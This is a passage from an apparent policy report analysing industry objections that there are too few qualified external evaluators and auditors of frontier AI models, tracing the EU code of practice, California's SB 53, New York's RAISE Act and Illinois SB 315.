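Microsoft joined these conditions with "and", so all of them must hold. The second draft had very similar conditions about added risk and missing expertise, but joined them with "or". The table compares the rules for a developer that can find a qualified assessor. If the developer cannot find one, none of these versions requires an outside test.

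| Does the model add risk? | Does the developer lack expertise? | Second draft | Third draft and final code | Microsoft's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Required | Required | Encouraged |
| Yes | No | Required | Required | Not encouraged |
| No | Yes | Required | Not required | Not encouraged |
| No | No | Not required | Not required | Not encouraged |

A leading developer with a new, more capable model would usually be in the row where the model adds risk and the company has its own experts. Under Microsoft's proposal, the code would not even encourage that developer to bring in outside evaluators. Microsoft may have meant the list more loosely than it was worded, but taken literally, the proposal would exempt the companies with the most powerful models and the largest testing teams, which is the outcome cep was worried about.

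The condition about expertise also rests on the assumption that outsiders are needed only to supply missing knowledge. The chairs had given another reason in the third draft, where they suggested a recital on how external assessors could provide "independent assurance". More in-house expertise does not remove the commercial reasons a developer may have to interpret an ambiguous result generously.

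### Whether the positions fit together

By April 2025 the scarcity of assessors was no longer a strong argument against requiring external assessment, because the third draft already contained an exception for it. A developer that searched properly and found no assessor could go ahead without one, though it had to allow for the extra uncertainty. Microsoft still cited the scarcity in asking the drafters to make external assessment optional.

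Microsoft argued that outside assessment should be optional, with no date at which that would change. It could have answered instead that an exception for developers who find no qualified evaluator does not help much when there are a few. If there are five qualified teams in the world and all of them are busy, a developer may have to wait, pay a great deal or accept a weak team. That would have been a decent argument for a longer grace period, or for letting developers share the results of one evaluation.

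In the paper, Microsoft asked the drafters to "adjust the framing" of any qualifications for external evaluators, but did not oppose qualifications outright. It made the request because no standards existed for assessing evaluators' readiness and quality, and it warned that fixing norms too early might exclude useful kinds of assessor. It went further on developers' own testing teams, asking for the prescriptive requirements to be removed.

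Loosening the qualifications makes sense if few people have the listed credentials, because a broader list allows more people to do the work. But Microsoft also made its encouragement depend on finding "qualified" assessors. Without an accepted way to tell who is qualified, the developer has to decide for itself, and it can always decide that nobody is. The claim that experts are few has a similar weakness, because counting them requires some idea of who is an expert.

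The immature science is also a problem for developers' own tests, and Microsoft was consistent about this, objecting to fixed credentials for its own staff on the same grounds. But if nobody can yet say which tests are valid, a second team using different methods is more useful than it would be in a mature field.

Microsoft's requests are hardest to reconcile on access. In a February 2025 paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, it objected to an expectation that developers would, on request, give external evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. It said this went far beyond current norms, under which developers gave access to select assessors, subject to strict security and confidentiality rules. In April it asked the drafters to put less emphasis on access to model internals, data and computing power.

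Some of that caution is reasonable. Giving an evaluator deep access to an unreleased model creates another way for someone to steal it, and under the third draft, developers were to give only the lowest level of access sufficient for rigorous tests. But as Charnock and colleagues argue, outside tests are less likely to be valid when evaluators lack time, support and computing power. A company that wants to limit those resources is in a poor position to oppose mandatory external tests by questioning their validity.

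Microsoft suggested alternatives, including outside contributions to a developer's own tests, arrangements for reporting flaws, and bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. These use outsiders' skill and can turn up problems that a formal evaluation would miss. They also leave the developer more control over what gets tested and when, although an independent researcher can still find problems that embarrass the developer.

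Microsoft's use of Recital 114 was also somewhat selective. In February it had complained that the copyright section seemed to "conflate recitals of the AI Act with enforceable obligations", yet two months later it relied on a recital to argue against an obligation. Both positions are defensible, because a recital can help interpret a law without creating a duty. But Microsoft went further than the text when it wrote that the recital explicitly allows providers to choose.

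### The exception in the final code

The Commission released the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after its original deadline. The rules on outside testing are in Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Besides running its own tests, a developer must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", unless one of two exceptions applies.

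One exception covers "a similarly safe or safer model". The developer must compare the new model with a reference model whose risks it has already accepted, or that was on the market before the code came out. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. Few new flagship models are likely to qualify, since developers usually release them because they can do more.

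The other exception, which makes the capacity form of the objection a rule, applies when signatories "fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators" despite "early search efforts (such as through a public call open for 20 business days)". They must also have promptly notified the evaluators they identified.

This exception is broader than it first appears. The code gives the public call only as an example, so a developer could argue that another kind of search was good enough. Earlier drafts excused developers that failed to *identify* an assessor, but the final code excuses those that fail to *appoint* one, so a company that found suitable teams but could not agree terms with any of them could arguably still qualify.

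The definition of "adequately qualified" has a similar effect. Evaluators need "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk" and must be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations". They also need appropriate information security and, if they will see commercially confidential information, must have agreed to protect it. An expert who rejects a developer's confidentiality terms may therefore count as unqualified. In the third draft, the chairs had accepted that developers could turn an evaluator away for this reason even if it left them with nobody qualified. A developer could therefore use the scarcity exception because of a contract dispute.

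The final code makes it easier to qualify as an expert. The third draft would have required several members of each evaluation team to have at least one qualification from a fixed list, such as a relevant PhD. In the final version, Samwald and colleagues call the list "indicative". For a nascent field, they also accept experience gained by studying the field or working in a neighbouring one. This is close to what Microsoft had asked for, though other companies may have wanted the same. The change makes it harder to argue that qualified evaluators are scarce.

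Microsoft did not get its main request. The code still requires signatories to obtain outside evaluation, even if they have expert staff. The drafters also kept harmful manipulation on the list of risks that every signatory must assess. Microsoft had wanted it removed because it considered the risk especially hard to measure in a model on its own.

That list also includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over a model. The code applies the duty to each risk separately, so a developer that found evaluators for cyberattacks but none for manipulation could not justify skipping the cyber evaluation by saying that evaluators in general are few.

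The second and third drafts let developers use assessors "recognised by the AI Office", and the chairs had mentioned a list of them. Official recognition might have eased the shortage, since it would have given developers a pool to choose from and made it difficult to claim that nobody was qualified. Appendix 3.5 of the final code does not include it. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help, but other developers make the first judgement about who is adequate.

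### What a developer must do to use the exception

A developer that goes without outside evaluators has to explain in its model report how it met the conditions. It also has to consider the "additional uncertainty arising from the absence of independent external evaluations" when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

In the invented hacking test, a model needs extra safeguards once it completes 50 of the 100 tasks. Suppose the developer's own team gets it to complete 45 and no outside team is available. If the developer assumes that outsiders might have got 3 more, the model stays below the threshold at 48, but if it allows for 10 more, the model passes it at 55. The code requires a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation, but does not specify its size. Using the exception could therefore lead a cautious company to add safeguards that a less cautious one might avoid.

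The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, far longer than the week or less that Apollo Research and AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A public call for evaluators lasting 20 business days, followed by tests of the same length, would take eight weeks, plus the time needed to choose a team, sign a contract and set up access. A developer that starts looking a month before release will probably fail to appoint anyone in time. The word "early" is meant to rule this out, but the code does not define it.

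This rule is most useful to the capacity argument because it requires evidence. A developer that believes there are too few evaluators can issue a call and see who replies. If good teams decline because they are fully booked, the developer can report that as strong support for the claim. If they apply and the developer rejects them, the AI Office can ask why. Such evidence is better than general arguments about the size of the field, which most of the lobbying relied on.

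The scarcity exception also covers only evaluations during a full risk assessment, such as the one before release. After release, a developer must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the version of its model that is most capable in each risk area, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement has no exception for scarcity, though it has one for similarly safe models. The developer may set criteria for applicants, but it may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

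This kind of access should help increase the number of qualified people, because researchers who cannot yet meet the pre-release criteria can gain experience on released models and apply later. It cannot replace testing before release, because customers will already have access to anything dangerous that these researchers find.

### Finding out whether anyone has used it

The AI Office receives the full model report, including any explanation for the lack of outside evaluators. The public may get much less, because developers have to publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The summary has to describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but it does not have to disclose that the developer looked for outside evaluators and found none.

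A company could therefore have used the exception without the public learning of it, and the lack of any mention in its published documents would prove little. One clue would be a public call for evaluators followed by a release that names no outside team. Another would be a safety report that describes outside tests for only some of the code's risks, though the developer might instead have relied on the separate exception for similarly safe models.

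Outside groups have begun to assess developers against the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (November 2025) compared the code's provisions with the testing practices of eight developers, including three from China. It summarised the scarcity exception as applying when evaluators "cannot be secured after reasonable efforts". Such a comparison can identify companies that used no outside testers, but checking whether they looked for any requires the model reports or the companies' own records.

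The Commission has been able to demand such records only recently. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers include requesting information, getting access to models and recalling them. During the first year, a developer that gave a weak reason for having no outside evaluators faced little immediate risk of a Commission penalty. That year also gave developers more time to prepare than the grace period the chairs had offered in the third draft.

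Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to check a developer's claim that evaluators are scarce. It can ask when the developer began looking for one, who applied and what terms the developer offered. This should be manageable, because the Commission expects the safety chapter to concern only a "small number" of companies.

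## California and New York in 2025: an audit clause for 2030 is added and removed

The EU dealt with the shortage of evaluators by writing an exception into its code of practice, while California tried a long delay. On 16 July 2025, six days after the Commission released the final code, a California Assembly committee amended SB 53, Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047, to require yearly outside audits starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give the auditing business time to grow. Lawmakers had removed the clause by early September.

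Trade groups had hardly mentioned auditors while fighting SB 1047. In 2025 some of them criticized the audits directly, and their letters show what remained of the competence objection when the deadline was more than four years away.

### The working group's case for outside assessment

Fei-Fei Li led the working group that Newsom convened after his veto, together with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out on 17 June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted it at length in its July analysis of SB 53.

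The working group argued that transparency is limited because developers can disclose only what they know, and on their own they do not fully understand the risks of their models. It called third-party risk assessment "essential" for filling this gap. It wrote that thousands of people are willing to test models for risks, far more than any company employs, and that they bring a wider range of backgrounds and disciplines and have no commercial ties to the developer. The group suggested that states could draw on the expertise of federal AI institutions for standardised tests.

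Many outsiders are willing to test AI models and can get a released chatbot to say something harmful, but far fewer can find out whether an unreleased model would help someone make a biological weapon. People who commented on the draft report in March had raised this problem, telling the working group that the evaluation ecosystem was immature, that standards and measurement science were lacking, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models.

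The working group mostly discussed evaluations of risk, which often depend on elicitation. It also distinguished true third parties from contractors whom a developer pays. The Assembly committee cited all this to support a rather different kind of review, a compliance audit by a firm that the developer would hire.

### An audit of the developer's own rules

SB 53 let each large developer design its own safety protocol, as long as it published the protocol and followed it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, described this as the basis of the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). In its analysis, the committee compared letting developers assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams. It proposed that an auditor check developers' compliance, and Wiener agreed. The committee then passed the amended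 bill by 10 votes to 0.

From 1 January 2030, a developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol over the past year, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to determine compliance.

In the invented hacking test, an auditor would report a breach if it found a logged score of 60, above the threshold of 50, and no extra safeguards. If the protocol promised only "appropriate measures" for capable models, the auditor would report that it was impossible to tell whether the developer had kept its promise. This second duty was a sensible addition because it would have let auditors report the vagueness of safety frameworks, which would otherwise have obstructed the audit.

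Auditors under SB 53 would also have had a narrower job than those under SB 1047, who would have had to judge whether a developer took "reasonable care". The SB 53 auditors would have checked whether a developer had kept its own promises, though some of those promises might have concerned the quality of its tests.

The clause also required each auditor to employ or contract at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. Homewood and colleagues suggested much the same pairing for the more ambitious kind of review. The developer would have had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the law, plus any other material the auditor reasonably needed.

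The audit clause was weakest in its oversight of auditors. The committee's amendments did not define "independent", set up any accreditation, or assign an agency to write audit standards. A developer would have kept the full report for five years, but the attorney general would have received only a high-level summary, making a careless audit hard to detect. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a penalty of at most $10,000, compared with up to $10 million for a developer.

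The committee acknowledged doubts about whether there were enough qualified auditors. It chose the 2030 start to give what it called a "nascent industry" four years to prepare, and argued that government should help create useful markets that do not arise by themselves. But the clause's only measure to help create an audit market was the 2030 start date. SB 1047's June 2024 draft had included an accreditation scheme as well as a deadline.

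### What trade groups wrote about SB 53's auditors

The Business Software Alliance (2025), or BSA, a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made the most detailed case against the clause on 21 August. It called the reliance on audits premature. It wrote that the auditing ecosystem was immature and that, even with the delay, it was "unclear" whether the ecosystem would be ready. BSA said that businesses had few established ways to choose a reputable auditor and that auditors had no uniform standards to apply. It said AI first needed something similar to the professional standards that guide auditors in accounting and financial services.

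BSA's objection was mainly about standards and partly about capacity. BSA did not claim that outsiders were less able than developers' own staff.

Parts of the argument concerned a different kind of audit. BSA wrote that the ecosystem was "not fully equipped to assure the performance of an AI system", but SB 53 would not have required auditors to do that. BSA also asked how an auditor could assess compliance when the bill's definitions were so vague. The auditor would mostly have worked from the developer's protocol, which the developer could make as precise as it liked, and would have had to report any passages too unclear to check.

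The complaint about choosing an auditor was stronger. A developer in 2030 would have had no list of approved firms, and a court might later have decided that the developer's auditor was unqualified or not independent. Accreditation would have solved this, but BSA instead recommended internal impact assessments and other measures from NIST's risk management framework.

BSA's second objection was that auditors might see trade secrets and personal data, and that access to the system itself could create a security risk. BSA also said the summary for the attorney general came with no protection for confidential information. This was overstated, because the committee's amendments exempted the summaries from California's public records law and kept trade secrets out of the attorney general's published report. But the amendments let the attorney general share summaries with other parts of government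 and did not give developers a right to redact them first.

The Consumer Technology Association (2025), or CTA, wrote to Newsom on 12 August asking him to veto SB 53 and four other bills. It had "major concerns" about the audits and cited "feasibility, scope, and privacy risks", but did not explain why the audits would be infeasible. It said these had also been among the problems with SB 1047. But CTA had not mentioned auditors when it and SIIA asked Newsom to veto that bill a year earlier. It may have raised the matter elsewhere, or audits may have seemed a bigger problem once they were among the strictest requirements left in a much lighter bill.

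In a joint letter in July 2025, before the audit clause existed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, warned against letting bodies "without subject matter expertise" redefine which companies SB 53 covered. They meant the attorney general, so this was another case of business groups doubting the state's competence. The passages of their September letter that the committee printed do not mention auditors, but lawmakers had already dropped the audits by then.

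The committee's analyses include no criticism of the clause from a frontier developer itself. OpenAI, Google and Meta are not on the July or September lists of registered supporters and opponents, though they may well have lobbied lawmakers in other ways. OpenAI is linked to the August letter through its membership of BSA, but a trade association's letter does not show what each member thinks. The accounting firm EY, which could have expected to sell such audits, is also a BSA member. Google, Meta and Anthropic are not on BSA's membership list.

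### A comparison: decision software and health AI

The bluntest statements about auditors that summer concerned other kinds of AI. Bauer-Kahan's bill AB 1018 covered automated decision systems, software that helps decide things like who gets a job, a loan or a flat. It would also have required yearly compliance audits of developers from 2030.

On 13 August the California Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than 20 other groups, including CCIA and TechNet, asked senators to delete the audit requirement. They called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent", said that perhaps only one company offered the service the bill required, and complained of a lack of "qualified, let alone trusted" auditors. They also wrote that developers were "fully competent" to do the assessments themselves because nobody knows their systems better.

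The letter makes the capacity objection and something close to the skill objection. But the coalition also explained, correctly, that the auditor would not redo the developer's assessment, only check that the developer had followed the law. If so, it doesn't matter that the developer knows its system better than the auditor does, just as shareholders still want a company's books audited even though its finance staff know them best.

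The coalition's argument about liability was stronger. AB 1018 set no standards for auditors and did not hold them liable for their mistakes, so a developer could be punished for an error by an auditor the law had forced it to hire. SB 53 did make auditors liable, but only for small sums.

Shortages of auditors also matter far more for decision software than for frontier models, because AB 1018 covered businesses of every size in more than a dozen fields. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose ten frontier developers each need an audit by six people lasting four months, while 5,000 decision systems each need only two people for one month:

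frontier developers: 10 × 6 × 4 = 240 person-months, or 20 full-time auditors

decision systems: 5,000 × 2 × 1 = 10,000 person-months, or about 833 full-time auditors

Four big accounting firms could probably find 20 people between them in four years, even if several had to be specialists. Finding more than 800 would be much harder. The real numbers could be quite different, but a claim about the supply of auditors under AB 1018 does not automatically apply to SB 53.

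On the same day that it amended SB 53, the committee added audits to SB 503, a bill about bias in medical AI. CTA objected that the audit ecosystem for SB 503 was "immature and lacks industry standards", and that the cost would fall hardest on small health care providers. The first objection questioned auditors' competence more clearly than CTA's objection to SB 53 in the same letter.

ATA Action (2025), a telehealth group, noticed a contradiction in SB 503. The bill described an audit of a developer's processes for finding and reducing bias, yet required the developer to submit the AI system itself to the auditor. ATA Action said this suggested an audit of the system, which it found troubling because no framework or standards existed for one. Its distinction between auditing processes and auditing a system is the same as the one between compliance audits and capability evaluations, and its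 complaint about missing standards is strongest against audits of a system.

### What a four-year delay should have changed

If the only problem is a shortage of auditors today, a 2030 deadline should mostly solve it. Audit firms would know that a market was coming and roughly how large it would be. They would have time to hire people, learn from voluntary reviews and agree on methods. If auditors were still scarce in 2029, lawmakers could postpone or narrow the requirement.

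BSA answered that the auditing ecosystem might still not be mature by 2030. That was possible, but BSA did not estimate how many auditors the bill would need or how long it takes to train one, and it did not name a date that would be late enough. Without these details, the same objection could apply to a 2035 deadline.

The California Chamber of Commerce coalition rejected delay more firmly in its letter on AB 1018, writing that a five-year wait merely "kicks them down the road", where "them" refers to its concerns about cost, secrecy and the lack of auditors. Cost and secrecy would be just as much of a problem in 2030, but a shortage of auditors might not be. In an earlier letter on the bill, from April, the California Chamber of Commerce (2025) and its allies had predicted that compulsory audits would create a monopoly at first and "a costly cottage industry tomorrow". A cottage industry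 consists of many small firms, so they evidently expected a mandate to increase the supply of auditors.

For frontier models, four years was arguably longer than necessary. The big accounting firms already had the compliance experience and could have hired or contracted a specialist to meet the technical requirement. Because there were only a few developers to audit, one specialist might have served on several teams. The committee's evidence of a shortage came largely from comments about evaluators, who need rarer skills than most of this audit required. The committee could have defended a start in 2027 or 2028, perhaps with a simpler audit in the first year.

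A distant deadline also gives firms little reason to train people early, so much of the preparation might have happened in the last year or two before 2030. Lawmakers could have used the time better by, for example, requiring the state to accredit auditors by 2028 or funding trial audits.

### Why the clause fell anyway

The bill still required audits on 20 August, when the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) considered the bill's costs. The requirement was gone about two weeks later. A summary of the 2 September version (California Legislature, 2025) lists no audit requirement, and an analysis of the 5 September version (California Legislature, 2025) lists the removal of the audits first among 13 recent changes.

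When the bill came back for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that lawmakers had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The committee did not say whose concerns led lawmakers to drop the audits, or whether the reason was competence, confidentiality or cost.

Most of the other changes had nothing to do with auditors. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and took away the attorney general's power to change the bill's scope. They seem to have removed the audit requirement as part of a general effort to make the bill easier to accept. If the supply of auditors had been their main worry, they could have kept the requirement and moved its date to 2032, or let a developer skip the audit when it could not find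 an auditor, as the EU had done in July.

BSA also wanted to keep confidential material away from auditors, which suggests that ending the shortage of competent auditors would not have satisfied the opponents. Their objection about competence may still have been sincere.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after the audit clause was removed. The company was not among the bill's supporters in July. Its letter, which the committee printed in September, describes developers confidentially giving the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The July version had required developers to publish those assessments, so Anthropic was supporting the amended text. The company does not mention audits in the printed letter. It praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. This evidence does not establish whether Anthropic would have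 supported the bill with the audits in it, or whether it had asked for their removal. In 2024 it had listed third-party auditors first among its suggestions for keeping regulation adaptable, so outright hostility to audits is unlikely.

### What the law still requires

SB 53 became law without the audit clause. A large developer must describe in its safety framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to involve any. A developer could presumably comply by explaining that it relies on its own staff.

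The September amendments weakened other provisions about outsiders too, and the committee's July text and its September summary differ in several places.

| Subject | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Outside evaluators, in the release report | Results of their assessments, the time and access they had, whether they were independent, and limits on what they could disclose | Extent of their involvement |
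| Whether outsiders could reproduce the developer's tests | Developer must describe | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

Removing the rule about time and access got less attention than removing the audits, but it matters for the competence objection. The July text would have required developers to publish much of what a reader needs to interpret a low score from an outside team. Over a few years, the reports would have provided evidence on whether outsiders fell short because they lacked skill or because they lacked access.

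The committee also pointed out that the bill no longer protected outside testers and auditors as whistleblowers, because lawmakers had removed contractors from the people it covered. An outside evaluator who tells the attorney general that a developer is ignoring its own framework therefore takes a greater risk than an employee with a safety role who reports the same thing.

The working group called its approach "trust but verify", and Anthropic wrote that SB 53 puts this into practice through disclosure. But the law provides little verification. In the invented case, suppose the developer logs a score of 60, releases the model without extra safeguards and publishes a summary saying that it followed its framework. It has broken the law twice, by ignoring the framework and by lying about it. The attorney general can sue, but somebody has to discover the violation first, and no outsider has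 the job of reading the test log. An employee might report it, or an accident might reveal it.

The committee had made this criticism itself in July, when it wrote that safe and verifiable development would "necessarily require third-party verification". By September it was describing the new enforcement system as much more lenient than SB 1047's. Its July conclusion said the bill would give "insight and scrutiny" into how companies develop their models, and the September version changed this to "some" insight and scrutiny.

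### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also lost an audit clause, apparently before California added its own. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul. In July, the California committee called the New York bill's independent audits "arguably the most significant difference" from SB 53 and treated them as a reason to add audits in California. But the committee's footnote links to an earlier version of the New York bill. Its September analysis repeated the comparison but left out the audits, although they would again have been a major difference from SB 53.

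New York's legislators had therefore probably removed the clause before they voted in June. If so, the California committee was following an example that New York had already dropped, and CTA was wrong when it complained in August that the New York bill would require audits. The committee did not say why the clause was removed, so New York's decision is not evidence that lawmakers there doubted the auditors' competence.

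## Illinois and California in 2026: a required audit, and a register of auditors

Illinois kept its audit clause after California and New York had dropped theirs. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. From 2028 it will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California's legislature had passed a similar requirement in SB 1047, but no governor had signed one before. MeriTalk reports that the Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

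Two months later, California created a state register of AI auditors but did not require frontier developers to hire one. Trade groups had called the Illinois audits premature because nobody certifies auditors or sets standards for them. Some of those groups had also opposed California's attempts to fill those gaps.

### What the Illinois audit covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Requires Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Labs* (2026), an unsigned blog post, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others as the developers likely to meet that threshold. According to Davis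 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and the audit is the most notable addition.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework also starts in January 2028. That is probably why *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, gives January 2028 as the effective date of the whole act.

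The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which requires a developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The section also covers the risk summaries that a developer publishes with each new model, and those it sends the state every three months about models it uses internally. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess internal controls in detail and describe the audit's methods and evidence. The lead auditor must sign the report.

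The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Show Your Work* (2026), calls this audit "relatively modest" because the auditor does not evaluate what a model can do or whether its safeguards are adequate. But Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations", and Cooley expects auditors to check whether safeguards work.

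The text mostly supports the NYU reading, except for Section 10's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose that in the invented hacking test, the developer's team makes little effort, records a score of 40 and announces that the model poses no serious hacking risk. The act excuses a wrong statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith. To decide whether this one was reasonable, the auditor would have to judge the quality of the test, which requires knowledge of elicitation.

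The act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that hired such a specialist in 2027 could arguably qualify by 2028.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The act has no waiting period for auditors who used to work for the developer, but the report must name everyone involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

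The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The access clause does not mention interviews, though Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, thinks access to people matters most.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. This improves on the clause California removed from SB 53, which would have given the attorney general only a high-level summary. If the redactions leave enough detail to judge, other experts will be able to read how an Illinois auditor worked and criticise a careless audit.

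A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The act does not penalize careless auditors, create a list of approved ones, or assign a state body to write audit standards. It also has no exception like the EU's for a company that looks for an evaluator but fails to appoint one.

### A senator's neighbour

The requirement that auditors be competent came from an objection by John Curran, the Senate Republican leader. At a committee hearing on 13 May, he said he saw nothing in the bill to stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, as Capitol News Illinois reported in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The following week lawmakers added rules on who may audit, what audits should include and how to protect confidential information. They also moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028. The changes reflected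 requests from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill.

Curran's complaint was more useful than most of the objections raised in California because he pointed to a gap that lawmakers could fill. On 20 May, Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet told the committee that even with the changes, private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

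Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected to the cost, saying such companies have few or no lawyers. Very few start-ups earn $500 million a year, but Kudon argued that more companies would reach that threshold as the industry grows.

### Trade groups: no auditors, no methods, no standards

The Consumer Technology Association (2026) wrote to the bill's sponsor on 22 May that "a sufficient market of qualified auditors does not yet exist", and that companies might therefore break the law because they could not find an auditor to hire. It added that there was no consensus on the standards auditors should follow.

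Four days later, NetChoice went further in testimony to a House committee. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, its vice president Amy Bos (2026) wrote that developers would face fines unless they found "non-existent auditors" to carry out undefined audits using standards that nobody had written. NetChoice objected that the bill set a date without providing any way to establish methods, standards and certification. Bos wrote that this was "not a complaint that the market needs time to develop".

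This is a better argument than BSA's against SB 53, because it explains why a delay might not help. If nobody has the job of writing a standard, there may still be none in 2028.

NetChoice overstated the gap, though. In the testimony, Bos wrote that the bill contained no standards for what audits should assess, but the act lists what the auditor must check and report. Bos also attacked a ban on releasing models with "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk, neither of which is in the law Pritzker signed. On 2 June, Bos (2026) asked Pritzker for a veto in a letter with the same title as the testimony. By then NetChoice had dropped those complaints but kept the one about auditors, and it suggested that the governor could strike out the audit clause and sign the rest.

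The Computer & Communications Industry Association, CCIA (2026), sent its own veto request on 5 June. It wrote that "no credible or standardized ecosystem currently exists" for such audits, and that auditors had no recognised certification, licensing or oversight. NetChoice's letters contain almost the same two sentences, so the groups' agreement is weak evidence that each had looked into the supply of auditors.

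CCIA also proposed that Illinois copy Virginia, which had ordered a study of whether independent verification of AI is feasible, including whether objective metrics exist and whether the state could license the verifiers. NetChoice had asked for a similar study and wanted no audit requirement until someone had completed it and built what was missing. A study would be a reasonable first step for a state unsure whether auditors existed, but it would not train any, and neither group proposed a deadline for the work that would follow.

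According to AnIntent, Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, wrote to lawmakers on 27 May, the day the House voted. The NYU centre says the group, along with NetChoice and CCIA, argued that the audits were premature without certified auditors, methods or agreed safety standards.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill

Two of the companies that would have to hire these auditors testified in favour. OpenAI told lawmakers that it wanted to build a national standard state by state, focused on the most capable models and the worst harms. According to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had told WIRED that the company's policy work now centred on passing a series of similar state laws.

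That is a reason to want uniform rules and has little to do with auditors' abilities. OpenAI evidently thought uniform rules were worth accepting an extra audit. Kudon cited the same goal against the bill, complaining that Illinois had broken with the framework that California and New York shared.

Anthropic's reasons had more to do with risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quotes a June essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that dangers once abstract were "clearly here". He wanted frontier models to be tested and audited, as aircraft are. Anthropic had been more tentative in March 2024, when it wrote that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" and that the way to find out was to try a prototype.

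In the policy framework it published with the essay, Anthropic asked government to help increase the supply of outside evaluators by publishing standards for them, exploring a licensing system and arranging funding that would not tie them to any one developer. Anthropic did not claim that the supply was adequate, yet it also proposed that developers engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. These evaluators would judge the analysis in a developer's risk report and say whether they disagreed with it, which takes more technical skill than most of the Illinois audit.

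The two companies' support counts against NetChoice's claim that compliance is impossible, because they know the pool of outside experts from experience and would pay the fines if they could not hire anyone. But they can outbid most rivals when auditors are scarce, so their support does not show that there are enough good ones for every company.

### Will the auditors exist by 2028?

The NYU centre called the trade groups' argument weak. It wrote that the delay until 2028 gives developers, regulators and auditors enough time to prepare, and that the law will be a "catalyst" for auditing expertise, standards and methods across the country.

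January 2028 is just under 18 months after Pritzker's signature, but the practical lead time may be longer. The duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the audit requirement, so an auditor hired that January would have very little to examine. The act requires an audit each year but does not set a month, so the first full reports might not arrive until late 2028.

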